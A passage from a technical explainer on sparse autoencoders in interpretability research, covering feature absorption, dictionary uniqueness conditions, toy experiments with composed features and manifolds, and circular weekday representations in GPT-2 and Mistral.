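| Labrador, cheaper dictionary | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Other dog, either dictionary | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This is called absorption. It lowers the sparsity penalty on each labrador by the same amount as in the fur and whiskers example, and both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly. An ordinary encoder can produce the code with the lower penalty. If the dog latent's encoder direction is the "dog" direction minus the "labrador" direction, its activation is 1 − 1 = 0 for a labrador and 1 for any other dog.

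*A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that more absorption always lowers the loss for this kind of hierarchy. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1, p₁₁ the frequency of inputs with both features and p₁₀ the frequency of inputs with only the general one. The reconstruction error stays at zero, and the sparsity loss is p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀, which falls as δ rises. This formula assumes that the specific latent's activation stays at 1 as δ changes. If decoder vectors must have length 1, the sparsity loss for a labrador is instead 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which also falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41.

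The result can confuse someone interpreting the latents. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, describes a latent for words starting with S that is active on 95 per cent of them and inactive on an arbitrary 5 per cent, which other latents have absorbed.

Absorption also changes the angles between decoder vectors. The network represents "dog" and "labrador" at right angles, but their decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.71 in the dictionary with the lower training loss. Someone who looked only at the dictionary might conclude that the network represents the two features along similar directions.

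If the dictionary has no latent for labradors, the dog latent's direction shifts toward "labrador". When one dog in five is a labrador, the direction with the lowest squared error is 13 degrees from "dog".

### Conditions for a unique dictionary

Even when we know which kind of dictionary has the lowest loss, several dictionaries of that kind may achieve it. Differences in how the latents are numbered don't matter, but other differences do, because the random seed could determine which dictionary training produces.

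The classical theory of sparse dictionary learning gives conditions under which only one solution exists. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) reviews two quantities used in this theory. One is the spark of a dictionary, which is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of decoder vectors, meaning a set with a weighted sum that equals zero even though the weights are not all zero. If an activation vector had two different codes, each with at most m active latents, subtracting one code from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2m decoder vectors that equals zero. This is impossible if the spark is greater than 2m, so the code is then unique. With enough varied data, the dictionary is then unique too, apart from the order and scale of its latents.

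Seven weekday latents in a plane have a spark of 3, because no two of them are parallel but any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent. Codes with one active day are therefore unique, since the spark is more than twice the number of active latents. Codes with two active days are not always unique. For example, the direction halfway between Monday and Tuesday can be written as a weighted sum of those two vectors or of Sunday and Wednesday. Both codes have the same TopK loss with k = 2, but the L1 penalty is 1.11 for Monday and Tuesday and 4.49 for Sunday and Wednesday. The spark is a property of the whole dictionary, so three latents in one plane are enough to reduce it to 3, however well separated the others are.

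Computing the spark of a large dictionary is impractical. The mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two decoder vectors, is easier to calculate. If μ(2m − 1) < 1, any 2m decoder vectors are independent and the code is unique. Wang and colleagues give a weaker condition, μ(m − 1) < 1, but it is not sufficient. The weekday vectors have a coherence of 0.90, which meets this condition for m = 2, but codes with two active days are not unique.

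Realistic dictionaries are far from meeting the coherence condition. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) train autoencoders with 4,096 latents on 768-dimensional activations, with 40 latents active at a time. The condition requires every cosine to be below 1/79, or about 0.013. But with 4,096 vectors of length 1 in 768 dimensions, the root mean square of the cosines is at least 0.033, so no dictionary of this size can satisfy it. The classical guarantee is therefore unavailable, but the codes could still be unambiguous, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

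Nelson and colleagues point out two further obstacles. First, because activations cannot be negative, trained dictionaries often contain pairs of latents with nearly opposite decoder vectors, which pushes the coherence close to 1. Second, a sparse autoencoder's simple encoder may not find the best code even when the dictionary is fixed. They also prove that for some dictionaries, any sufficiently accurate encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs, so two sparse autoencoders with matching dictionaries can still produce different codes.

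Their positive result replaces the classical conditions with one that concerns only combinations of latents that actually occur. Take the latents active on either of two randomly chosen inputs. For any code z that uses only these latents, the decoder must roughly preserve length:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

Here D is the matrix of decoder vectors, and a small δ means that the active vectors are nearly at right angles. If two autoencoders satisfy this and reconstruct almost perfectly, and the data are varied enough, their dictionaries and codes must nearly agree, up to the order and sign of the latents. The data must include inputs that separate each pair of latents, so the result does not cover two latents that always occur together, as latents for fur and whiskers would.

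With one latent per weekday, two inputs together activate at most two of the seven latents, and δ must be at least the absolute value of the cosine between those latents' directions. This value is 0.62 for neighbouring days and 0.90 for the most distant ones, so the condition holds but gives a loose guarantee. If each input instead activated two latents in the plane, two inputs could together activate three or four. Three or more directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so no δ below 1 would work.

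### Rotation on a circle

When data are spread evenly around a circle, these conditions don't determine how the latents are rotated around it. Suppose a network represents hue as an angle in a plane and all hues are equally common. If any autoencoder's encoder and decoder vectors are all rotated by the same angle within the plane, it treats each hue as it previously treated another, so its average reconstruction error, L1 penalty and number of active latents don't change. Every loss described so far is therefore the same for all rotations, and where the latents end up depends on the seed and the random order of the training data.

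If seven evenly spaced latents cover the circle and one is active at a time, each covers an arc of 51.4 degrees. The average squared error is 0.064 wherever the arcs begin. The closest latents from two training runs can therefore be up to 25.7 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.90. With three latents, this gap can reach 60 degrees, with a cosine of 0.5. One run might then have a latent for reds and oranges where another has one for oranges and yellows, although both reconstruct the circle equally well.

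If the data consist of seven points, such as the weekdays, and each point has its own latent, the freedom to rotate the latents disappears. Rotating all seven by an angle ψ gives every day a squared error of sin²ψ, at least up to the midpoint between two days, where the error reaches 0.19. The error is zero only when the latents point exactly at the days, so every successful run should find the same seven directions.

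If a dictionary has four latents for the seven days of the week and only one latent can be active at a time, the error is lowest when three latents each represent a pair of neighbouring days and the fourth represents a single day. Any of the seven days can be the single one, so there are seven equally good dictionaries. One might pair Tuesday with Wednesday, and another Wednesday with Thursday. Discrete classes therefore determine the latents only if the dictionary has enough latents.

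Real representations of a weekday will be clusters rather than points. If each day spreads evenly over 15 degrees on either side of its centre, the difference in error between the best and worst rotations falls from 0.19 to 0.08. At 25.7 degrees on either side, the clusters fill the circle and the difference vanishes. With narrower clusters, the loss still favours one rotation, but more weakly than with points, and training may have more trouble finding it.

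### Recovery when features are extremely sparse

Some recent papers study sparse autoencoders directly rather than relying on the classical conditions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of data as the bottleneck model, with independent, identically distributed features that are each zero with probability S. Its autoencoder has no bias, uses the same weights to encode and decode, and is trained to minimise reconstruction error without an L1 penalty.

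Their main positive result concerns the limit as S approaches 1, where almost every non-empty input contains a single feature. If no two feature directions have a positive cosine and the dictionary has at least as many latents as there are features, the true directions achieve the lowest possible loss. With a single active feature, all interference is zero or negative, and the ReLU removes it.

The same dictionary can give misleading activations when several features are active at once. In one example from Cui and colleagues, three features have the values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two point in opposite directions. The latent activations are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature appears weaker than the first. In another example, three features with the values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 form a triangle, and the latent activations are 0.3, 0 and 0.

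The requirement that no cosine be positive excludes the weekday circle, where neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62. However, a remark in the proof notes that TopK can work with some positive cosines. With k = 1, it works for the weekdays because each day's own latent always has the largest reading.

Cui and colleagues also state that the true dictionary is the only optimal one when the number of latents equals the number of features. Their proof covers two features at right angles and extends the conclusion to every other arrangement, but the conclusion fails for some of them. One counterexample has four features pointing along the four half-axes of a plane, which satisfies every stated assumption. Four latents turned 30 degrees away from the features also reconstruct every point in the plane exactly, because each point is the sum of its components along the turned axes. With no sparsity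 penalty, the loss is zero at every rotation. An L1 penalty would rule out the turned latents, since the penalty for a single feature is 1 with aligned latents and 1.37 with turned ones. Allowing only one active latent would also rule them out.

The same four half-axes cast doubt on another of their theorems, that the true directions are optimal at any level of sparsity if the features form regular figures such as triangles. In the example above, the triangle dictionary leaves a squared error of 0.03, whereas four latents along the half-axes leave none. The printed proof checks only a first-order condition, which does not establish a minimum. Extreme sparsity therefore makes one latent per class a possible optimum, but ruling out the alternatives requires a sparsity constraint on the latents.

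### Constraints on any optimal dictionary

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) makes no assumption about how the data arise. Dorrell asks what must be true of any dictionary that no small change can improve. The loss has an L1 penalty, but there is no encoder, so each input gets the code that minimizes the loss. The results therefore don't depend on the limitations of a particular encoder, but a real autoencoder may not find codes this good.

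The resulting condition links the angle between two latents to how they are active together. Take all inputs on which latent i is inactive. On these inputs, divide the activation of latent j by its average over the whole dataset, and note the smallest and largest values. If θ is the angle between the two decoder vectors, an optimal dictionary must satisfy

smallest value ≤ 1 − cos θ ≤ largest value

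The "labrador" latent is inactive whenever the "dog" latent is inactive, so the smallest and largest values are both zero. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the two latents must have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both a general latent and a specific latent that is active only alongside it, whatever the angle between the features in the network.

The dictionary can avoid the problem by splitting "dog" into breeds, or by absorption, which leaves one latent for labradors and another for all other dogs. Dorrell describes absorption as splitting with a leftover category. Splitting and absorption both replace the hierarchy with mutually exclusive classes.

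Exclusive classes usually satisfy the full condition, which considers all latents at once. If class j occurs with frequency qⱼ and some inputs contain none of the classes, one latent per class passes when, for every class k,

Σⱼ≠ₖ qⱼ(1 − cos θₖⱼ) ≤ 1

For seven equally common weekdays arranged around a circle, the cosines between one day and the other six add up to −1. The left side is therefore 7q, the combined frequency of all the days, which is less than 1 whenever some tokens name no day. One latent per weekday easily satisfies the condition, even though neighbouring decoder vectors have a positive cosine. Classes that together occur on no more than half of the inputs satisfy it however their directions are arranged.

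Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an autoencoder with 24,576 latents trained on GPT-2's activations. About 3,700 latents were active often enough to test, and he found no violations among their 14 million or so ordered pairs on the kind of text used for training. On French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, he did find violations, mostly hierarchies. For example, one latent that responds to foreign words in English text was active on so much of the French text that common grammatical latents were active only alongside it. In English, those grammatical latents were almost always active without it.

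Passing the test is only weak evidence that a dictionary is optimal. The upper limit depends on the largest value, so a dictionary can pass because of a single token on which the labrador latent is active without the dog latent. If one labrador in a thousand were such an exception, absorbing the other 999 would still lower the loss. Dorrell also notes that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

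### How far splitting can go

If an input activates two latents, a single latent pointing at it could achieve the same reconstruction with less total activation. So when latents are plentiful, the loss is lowest when each input activates at most one latent, aligned with it. Dorrell shows that this requires one latent for each ray from the autoencoder's bias that contains data, not counting inputs closer to the bias than half the penalty weight. Inputs that differ only in strength lie on the same ray and can share a latent.

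In one dimension, the simplest case, there are at most two rays. When the penalty is small, a variable that is at its minimum on more than half of the inputs gets one latent, and a variable that is active more often gets two latents with opposite decoder vectors. Dorrell also trained a dictionary with 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, and only four latents ever became active, one for each arm.

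For classes around a circle, the number of rays makes the difference between discrete and continuous data decisive. Seven points seen from the centre give seven rays, so an eighth latent brings no benefit. A full circle has infinitely many rays, and every additional latent lowers the L1 cost a little. If the two nearest latents reconstruct each point of a circle of radius 1 exactly, the average costs are as follows:

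| Evenly spaced latents | Average L1 cost |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 |
| 7 | 1.07 |
| 12 | 1.02 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few latents, so in a dictionary of limited size, the next latent will soon be more useful elsewhere. In a language model, even the seven weekdays are unlikely to give exactly seven rays, because a token that names Monday also carries other information. A large dictionary can therefore keep splitting Monday into separate latents for different contexts.

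With enough latents, the optimisation problem also becomes convex, so every local minimum of the loss is a global one. Dorrell guarantees this for N inputs when there are at least N(N + 1)/2 latents, or about 500 billion for a million inputs. At any practical size, training can settle in a local minimum that isn't global, and two seeds can produce dictionaries that differ in both loss and latents.

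## Sparse autoencoders trained on data with known features

Researchers can work out in theory which dictionary has the lowest loss, but not which one training will produce. To study the second question, they train sparse autoencoders on data they generate, so they can compare every latent with the true features.

### Composed features

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tests Till's argument about combinations of features in one of the smallest experiments. The bottleneck model had two dimensions, and every training input contained one colour, red or blue, and one shape, circle or square. All four combinations were equally common. The model placed the two colours in opposite directions on one axis and the two shapes in opposite directions on a perpendicular axis.

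They then trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on the middle layer. The correct solution had four latents, one along each half-axis, but most decoder vectors pointed diagonally between the axes, so one latent represented "red circle", another "blue circle", and so on. Changing the learning rate or the weight of the penalty did not fix this. The composed latents were even cleaner when the strengths of the colour and the shape varied independently than when they were always equal, which surprised Anders and colleagues.

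The L1 penalty explains the preference for diagonals. Both dictionaries can reconstruct every input exactly. If the colour has strength a and the shape has strength b, the penalty is a + b with the true features and √2 times the larger of a and b with the composed ones. For strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average penalties work out as follows:

| Input | True features | Composed features |
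|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape, equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Colour and shape, independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Colour or shape alone | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The last row suggests that including inputs with a single feature could help. When Anders and colleagues made 75 per cent of the inputs single-feature, more autoencoders found the true features, but some still learned composed ones. With independent strengths, the average penalty at this proportion is about 0.63 for the true features and 0.77 for the composed ones, so the loss is lower for the true features. The autoencoders that still learned composed features therefore probably got stuck in local minima during training.

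Till had proposed another remedy, an extra penalty on the cosine similarity between decoder vectors. It did not help here, because the penalty depends only on the angles between the vectors, and these are the same for the four diagonals as for the four half-axes. When Anders and colleagues penalised the absolute values of the cosines, some decoder vectors collapsed onto each other. To separate again, a collapsed vector would have to pass through positions with a higher penalty.

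Two colours and two shapes are a special case, because there are as many combinations as features. Ten colours and ten shapes would give 20 features but 100 combinations, each present in one input in a hundred. Anders and colleagues expect autoencoders to learn the true features when there are many colours and shapes, except perhaps where a particular colour and shape nearly always occur together.

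### What each activation function can separate

In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that the choice of activation function also limits which classes a latent can isolate. They look at each latent's receptive field, the region of activation space in which the latent is active. A ReLU latent is active wherever w·x + b is positive, that is, on one side of a plane. A JumpReLU latent has the same kind of receptive field, with the plane shifted by its threshold. Either can respond to all of a class and nothing else only if a plane separates that class from all other inputs.

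TopK activates a latent only when its pre-activation is among the k largest. Without biases, doubling an input doubles every pre-activation, so the same latents stay active. Each latent's receptive field is therefore a pyramid with its tip at the origin, and TopK can separate classes that lie at different angles. However, it uses the same number of latents for every input, which suits classes that all vary in the same number of dimensions.

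Hindupur and colleagues mention the days of the week as an example of classes that planes cannot separate, but this depends on how much the days vary in strength, meaning their distance from the centre. If all seven days have a strength of 1, a ReLU latent with a threshold of 0.8 along the Monday direction responds only to Monday, because the projections of Tuesday and Sunday on that direction are 0.62. If the strengths vary, a Monday with a strength of 0.5 lies inside the triangle formed by the centre and full-strength Tuesdays and Sundays. No straight cut can separate that Monday from all the other days, although TopK with k = 1 would still identify it.

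To test the argument, Hindupur and colleagues generated six clusters of points in a plane, 60 degrees apart and alternately at distances 1 and 3 from the origin. A line can separate any outer cluster from the other five, but it can't do the same for an inner cluster, because the inner clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the outer ones.

They trained autoencoders with 128 latents and gave each latent an F1 score for each cluster. This score combines precision, the share of the latent's active inputs that belong to the cluster, with recall, the share of the cluster on which the latent is active. It is 1 if the latent is active on the whole cluster and nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1 for an outer cluster but no more than 0.5 for an inner one. A latent that is active on an inner cluster and both neighbouring outer ones would score 0.5. With a better-placed line between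 active and inactive inputs, it would include only one neighbour and score 0.67, so the trained latents scored below the highest value the geometry allows.

TopK had middling scores for both kinds of cluster, even though the clusters' angles differ. But F1 can be low even when classes don't share a latent. If ten latents each covered a different tenth of a cluster and nothing else, each would score only 0.18. Hindupur and colleagues therefore also compared whole codes by computing the cosine similarity between pairs of inputs' latent activations. With ReLU and JumpReLU, the codes for three of the clusters overlapped so much that an automatic grouping method put them together. With TopK, the overlap was mostly between pairs of clusters.

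A further experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with the same total variance spread over 6, 14, 30, 62 or 126 dimensions. The TopK autoencoders explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. The ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders used more latents for clusters with more dimensions. BatchTopK might also avoid TopK's limitation, because it lets the number of active latents vary between inputs, but the comparison did not include it.

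### Prototypes instead of directions

Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative called SpaDE, short for Sparsemax Distance Encoder. Each latent has a prototype wᵢ, which is a point in activation space, and the encoder measures the input's distance from every prototype:

z = sparsemax(−λ‖x − w₁‖², …, −λ‖x − wₘ‖²)

Here λ is a learned scale that controls sparsity. The sparsemax function replaces a list of numbers with the nearest list that has no negative entries and adds up to 1. This usually sets most entries to zero, so only latents with nearby prototypes stay active. Because activation depends on distance as well as angle, a latent can respond to an inner cluster without responding to the outer ones. The best SpaDE latents had an F1 score of 1 for both kinds of cluster, although the code comparison showed that SpaDE had divided one cluster in two.

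The advantage also appeared in a small transformer trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, where the classes were parts of speech. SpaDE's best latents isolated them perfectly. ReLU and JumpReLU latents had lower scores, and the sparsity setting that gave the best score differed between parts of speech.

Hindupur and colleagues considered only mutually exclusive classes, and SpaDE has trouble when several features are active at once. Suppose each input combines one of seven weekdays with one of ten topics, and the two sets lie in perpendicular subspaces. An ordinary autoencoder can add a weekday latent to a topic latent, so 17 latents are enough. SpaDE's activations must add up to 1, so its reconstruction is a weighted average of its prototypes. For the prototypes to match the inputs, each must combine a weekday with a topic, and covering every combination takes 70 prototypes.

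Bhalla and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the topic part of every input has length at least δ, and every prototype is within ε of some possible input, then every prototype is at least δ − ε away from every weekday on its own. They also trained SpaDE on activations from the language model Llama 3.1 8B, where it explained about 62 per cent of the variance, compared with 84 to 96 per cent for the other autoencoders they list. SpaDE may therefore be a good choice for exclusive classes in isolation, but it is a poor fit for activations that are sums of many features.

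### When a circle takes latents from rarer features

In the cluster experiment, 128 latents were available for six classes. A dictionary for a language model may have too few latents for all the features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat this as an allocation problem. Let pᵢ be the frequency of feature i, nᵢ the number of latents used for it, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) the lowest loss possible on that feature with that many latents. With N latents altogether, the best dictionary minimises

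Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), where Σ nᵢ = N

This formula assumes that each latent responds to a single feature and that different features lie in perpendicular subspaces. Neither assumption is fully realistic, and Michaud and colleagues point out that absorption violates the first.

Suppose a discrete feature is either absent or present with strength 1. When the feature is present, the loss is 1 if no latent represents it and about λ, the penalty weight, if one does. Adding more latents for the same feature doesn't lower the loss further. If all features are like this, an autoencoder with N latents represents the N most common features.

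With a circle, by contrast, the loss can keep falling as more latents cover shorter arcs. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders on points from a circle of radius 1, with 4, 8, 24 and other numbers of latents, and the loss levelled off only after dozens of latents. But each additional latent lowers the loss only slightly. In the previous section, the average L1 value fell by about 0.05 between 7 and 12 latents. With a penalty weight of 0.1, each of the five extra latents therefore lowers the loss by about 0.001 per input on the circle. A latent for an unrepresented discrete feature lowers it by 0.9 each time the feature occurs. Using the extra latents to tile the circle is therefore worthwhile only if points on the circle occur about 900 times as often as the discrete feature.

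Michaud and colleagues derive a general result using Ari Brill's mathematical model of how neural networks allocate capacity. They assume that the i-th most common feature has a frequency pᵢ proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on each feature falls as n^−β, where n is the number of latents that represent it. The best allocation then gives feature i a number of latents proportional to pᵢ^(1/(1+β)).

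If β is larger than α, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the dictionary size N. If β is smaller than α, additional latents bring too little benefit for rare features, and the most common manifolds take up most of the dictionary. The number of features with at least one latent grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large represents only about five times as many features. A single manifold can cause this. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold with a very small β and all others were discrete, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented only 3 million features.

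Michaud and colleagues measured a β this small, about 0.05, for hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, and the loss had still not levelled off at 10,000 latents. These points were all the same distance from the centre. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each half-axis. They consider this probably the strongest argument against the worry that, in practice, manifolds take up latents that would otherwise represent other features.

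The receptive fields that Hindupur and colleagues describe may explain why. A ReLU latent with a threshold of 0.9 is active within 26 degrees of its direction at distance 1 from the origin, within 63 degrees at distance 2, and never at distance 0.5. A single latent therefore cannot cover the same narrow range of angles at every distance, although narrow coverage would still lower the L1 penalty. If this is the reason, the result might not hold for TopK, whose receptive fields depend on angle. Michaud and colleagues tested ReLU and JumpReLU.

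They leave open whether autoencoders for real networks suffer from this problem. Their estimate of α is also doubtful. For two autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2, they plotted how often each latent is active against its frequency rank. The slopes were −0.57 and −0.74, from which they suggested an α between about 0.5 and 0.7. But by their own formula the slope should be −(1 + α), which would make α negative. The frequencies of latents may also differ from those of the underlying features if some latents tile a manifold.

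### Capture, shattering and dilution

The allocation model counts the latents on a manifold but doesn't describe how they work together. Bhalla and colleagues define one ideal arrangement, which they call subspace capture. An autoencoder captures a manifold with precision ε if there is a small, fixed group S of latents such that, for every point x on the manifold,

‖x − Σᵢ∈S zᵢ(x)dᵢ‖ ≤ ε

The weekday dictionary with four latents, one per half-axis, is close to this ideal. If more latents are available than the subspace requires, the autoencoder may instead tile the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways in which this can happen:

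| Arrangement | Latents used for the manifold | Latents active at one point | Activity within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Few | All or most of the group | Mostly together |
| Shattering | Many | One or very few | Rarely together |
| Dilution | Many | Several, overlapping with those at nearby points | Some together, some rarely |

They prove that capture occurs under certain conditions. The manifold must lie in a k-dimensional subspace spanned by k of the decoder vectors, the reconstruction error must be small, and the mutual coherence μ of the dictionary must satisfy

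μ < 1/(2k − 1)

This is the classical condition from the previous section, applied to the dimensions of one manifold. The proof replaces the trained encoder with an ideal procedure that repeatedly selects the best-fitting decoder vector, so it shows what is possible with a given dictionary, but not whether an ordinary encoder achieves it.

The proof also allows negative activations, which ordinary sparse autoencoders don't have, so the theorem does not guarantee that they capture a full circle around the origin. For a plane, the theorem requires μ < 1/3. Without negative activations, covering the circle takes at least three latents. Even if three latents are evenly spaced, their cosines are −0.5, so μ is at least 0.5. With four latents on the half-axes, μ is 1.

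To see what happens in training, Bhalla and colleagues built a benchmark with eight types of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments. They made six variants of each type, scaled all 48 shapes to the same average size, and placed each in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each input was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes, plus a tiny amount of noise. The researchers trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents on two million inputs, with k between 3 and 25.

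Because they knew each shape's contribution to every input, they could directly measure how well the latents captured each shape. For each shape, they selected about as many decoder vectors as the shape's subspace has dimensions, kept only the activations of the corresponding latents, and calculated how much of the shape's contribution those latents reconstructed. They also counted the latents that were regularly active on each shape and measured how widely the points that activated each latent were spread over the shape.

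When the number of active latents (k) was very small, the same latents represented several unrelated manifolds, and each manifold was scattered over different groups of latents. With a somewhat larger k, compact groups formed. With a large k, several redundant latents responded to each point, which is called dilution. So when k is too small, manifolds can share latents even if they are unrelated in the data.

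The best value of k depends on the measure. Reconstruction from a small group of latents was best near k = 4. Bhalla and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that estimates, for each pair of latents, whether activity in one makes activity in the other more or less likely, given the activity of all the others. The groups this model found matched the true shapes most clearly between about k = 8 and k = 16.

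The higher range fits the definition of capture better. The shapes have 2.6 dimensions on average, so an input containing four shapes varies in about ten dimensions. At k = 4, only one latent per shape can be active on average. For a circle with a latent on each half-axis, one active latent explains at most 82 per cent of the variation. The peak near k = 4 is therefore a compromise in which the shapes are not captured exactly.

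*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire's plain-language account of its study, places dilution between shattering and capture in terms of how much points on a manifold share latents. In the experiment, however, dilution came after capture as k increased.

### The same features in networks with different seeds

In all these experiments, the autoencoder's input comes from one known arrangement of features. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) asked whether autoencoders can show that two networks represent the same features when different random seeds have led the networks to arrange them differently.

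A neuron here is one entry of a network's middle layer. For independent features of equal variance, a neuron that represents a single feature and a neuron in another network that mixes n features equally have a correlation of at most 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features. If both networks mix features in pairs, but one combines features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while the other combines 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, the best matches have a correlation of only 0.5. Two networks that represent the same features can therefore look dissimilar when compared neuron by neuron.

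Longon and colleagues trained pairs of toy networks with 8, 16 or 32 neurons on 64 features of unequal importance, each active on 10 per cent of inputs. The two networks in a pair differed only in their random seeds. For the features that both networks represented, almost every neuron's best match in the other network scored below 0.5, so the seed changed how the networks combined the features.

They then trained a TopK autoencoder with 64 latents on each network and matched the latents of the two dictionaries by their activations. When the networks had 16 or 32 neurons, the latents matched much better than the neurons did. The score approached 1 with 32 neurons, where both networks represented nearly all the features. It fell with 8 neurons, perhaps because the two networks had few features in common. Autoencoders can therefore reveal that two networks represent the same features, but their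 latents won't match if the networks represent different ones.

The same comparison on image classifiers gave mixed results. In pairs of vision transformers trained from different seeds, latents matched better than neurons at both layers tested. In pairs of ResNet50 convolutional networks, latents matched better than neurons at a deep layer but worse at an intermediate one. Nobody knows the true features of these networks, and Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders might have constructed new representations rather than recovered existing ones.

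### What synthetic data leave out

Anders and colleagues list four properties of natural text that good synthetic data should reproduce: there are many more features than dimensions, most features are rare, some are far more common than others, and they occur in combination. In their own experiment, features do occur in combination, but the first property holds only loosely, with four features in two dimensions, and the other two are absent.

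The benchmark by Bhalla and colleagues is much larger, but by their own definition it has no superposition, because the subspaces of its 48 shapes have about 126 dimensions in total, slightly fewer than the 128 available. Randomly chosen subspaces still overlap, however. The shapes are also equally common and chosen independently, whereas in text a weekday is more likely to appear with a time or a date. Such correlations can lead to composed latents.

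The data are also either tight clusters or points spread evenly over a manifold. A language model's representations of weekdays may lie between these extremes, and only measurements on the model itself can show where.

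## Circles and other arrangements found in language models

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers use its activation vectors, and the dictionaries they train on those vectors, to infer how it arranges weekdays or months. They have found circles, curves and larger groupings, but they disagree about whether a circle is a single two-dimensional feature or a by-product of several simpler features.

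### From a dictionary to a circle of weekdays

Engels and colleagues did not search for weekdays in particular. They wanted a method that would find any group of latents that together represent something with more than one dimension. It has four steps:

1. Group the latents of a dictionary by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors.
2. Run many activation vectors through the autoencoder, but reconstruct each one using only the latents in one group. Skip any input on which the whole group is inactive.
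3. Find the principal components of these partial reconstructions and plot the points two components at a time.
4. Test whether the cloud of points breaks down into one-dimensional parts.

The partial reconstruction matters because the activation vector for "Monday" also carries information about the sentence, the topic and much else. Leaving out all other latents removes most of this other information.

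For GPT-2, the researchers took an existing autoencoder with about 25,000 latents for layer 7, divided the latents into 1,000 groups and looked at plots for roughly half of the groups. The three that stood out contained the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. For Mistral 7B, the researchers trained their own autoencoders with 65,536 latents. They linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours and kept only links with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. They inspected around 2,000 of the roughly 2,700 resulting groups at layer 8 and again found the days and the months, but nothing else that was clearly circular.

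The circle usually appears in the second and third principal components. The first reflects how strongly the group responds, so Engels and colleagues describe the whole shape as a cone. The direction all the days share also makes the group easier to find, because it raises the cosines between their decoder vectors. If it accounts for half of each vector's squared length and the circle for the other half, neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.81, compared with 0.62 on a flat circle. The most distant days have a cosine of 0.05, compared with −0.90.

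The method also separated two circles in perpendicular planes almost perfectly in a test on synthetic data. In a simpler test with one circle and ten latents, two training runs with different seeds placed the latents at different points on the circle but reached nearly the same sparsity loss, 1.27 and 1.28. The method can therefore recover the same circle from dictionaries whose individual latents differ.

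### When a circle counts as one feature

A scatter plot of latitude and longitude also fills two dimensions, but most people would call these two features. Engels and colleagues therefore define when a multi-dimensional feature is irreducible. Their definition treats a feature as a function that assigns a point to every input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, whose probability distribution has one of these forms:

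- Separable: p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), so the two parts are statistically independent. Latitude and longitude are their example.
- Mixture: p(a, b) = w·p₁(a)δ(b) + (1 − w)·p₂(a, b), where δ(b) means that b is exactly zero and the two distributions don't overlap. Their example is the breed of a dog when each breed has an axis of its own.

If no rotation and shift produces either form, the feature is irreducible. Real data never fit these formulas exactly, so two indices measure how close a cloud of points comes to each one. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one coordinate reduces uncertainty about the other, so a low index means that some rotation makes the coordinates nearly independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around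 a straight line, so a high index means that much of the cloud is effectively one-dimensional.

| Cloud of points | Separability index (bits) | Mixture index |
|---|---|---|
| Weekday group in GPT-2 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Synthetic irreducible feature | 2.68 | 0.18 |
| Synthetic reducible feature | 0.37 | 0.64 |

The weekdays fall between the two synthetic examples. Seven equally common points at the exact corners of a heptagon would score about 1.95 bits and 0.29, so the real group is less clean than the ideal on both measures. One likely reason is that responses vary in strength, and weak ones lie near the centre, where a single band can contain many of them.

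The definition also fits discrete classes poorly. Strictly, the mixture formula applies even to the perfect heptagon, because a line through any two days contains two sevenths of the distribution. The relaxed scores avoid this problem by measuring degree, but they can be combined in more than one way. Engels and colleagues averaged each index over several pairs of components, then multiplied the separability index by one minus the mixture index. Out of 1,000 groups, the days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. When they instead ranked the groups on each index separately and used the lower of each group's two positions, the days came 8th and the years 12th, but the months dropped to 105th.

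The tests can shorten a search, but someone still has to look at the plots, because several groups scored higher than the weekdays without showing an obvious pattern. Engels and colleagues say they don't know whether they failed to interpret some of these groups, whether most such features have more than two dimensions, whether the grouping missed some, or whether there are few to find.

### Order, and positions between the classes

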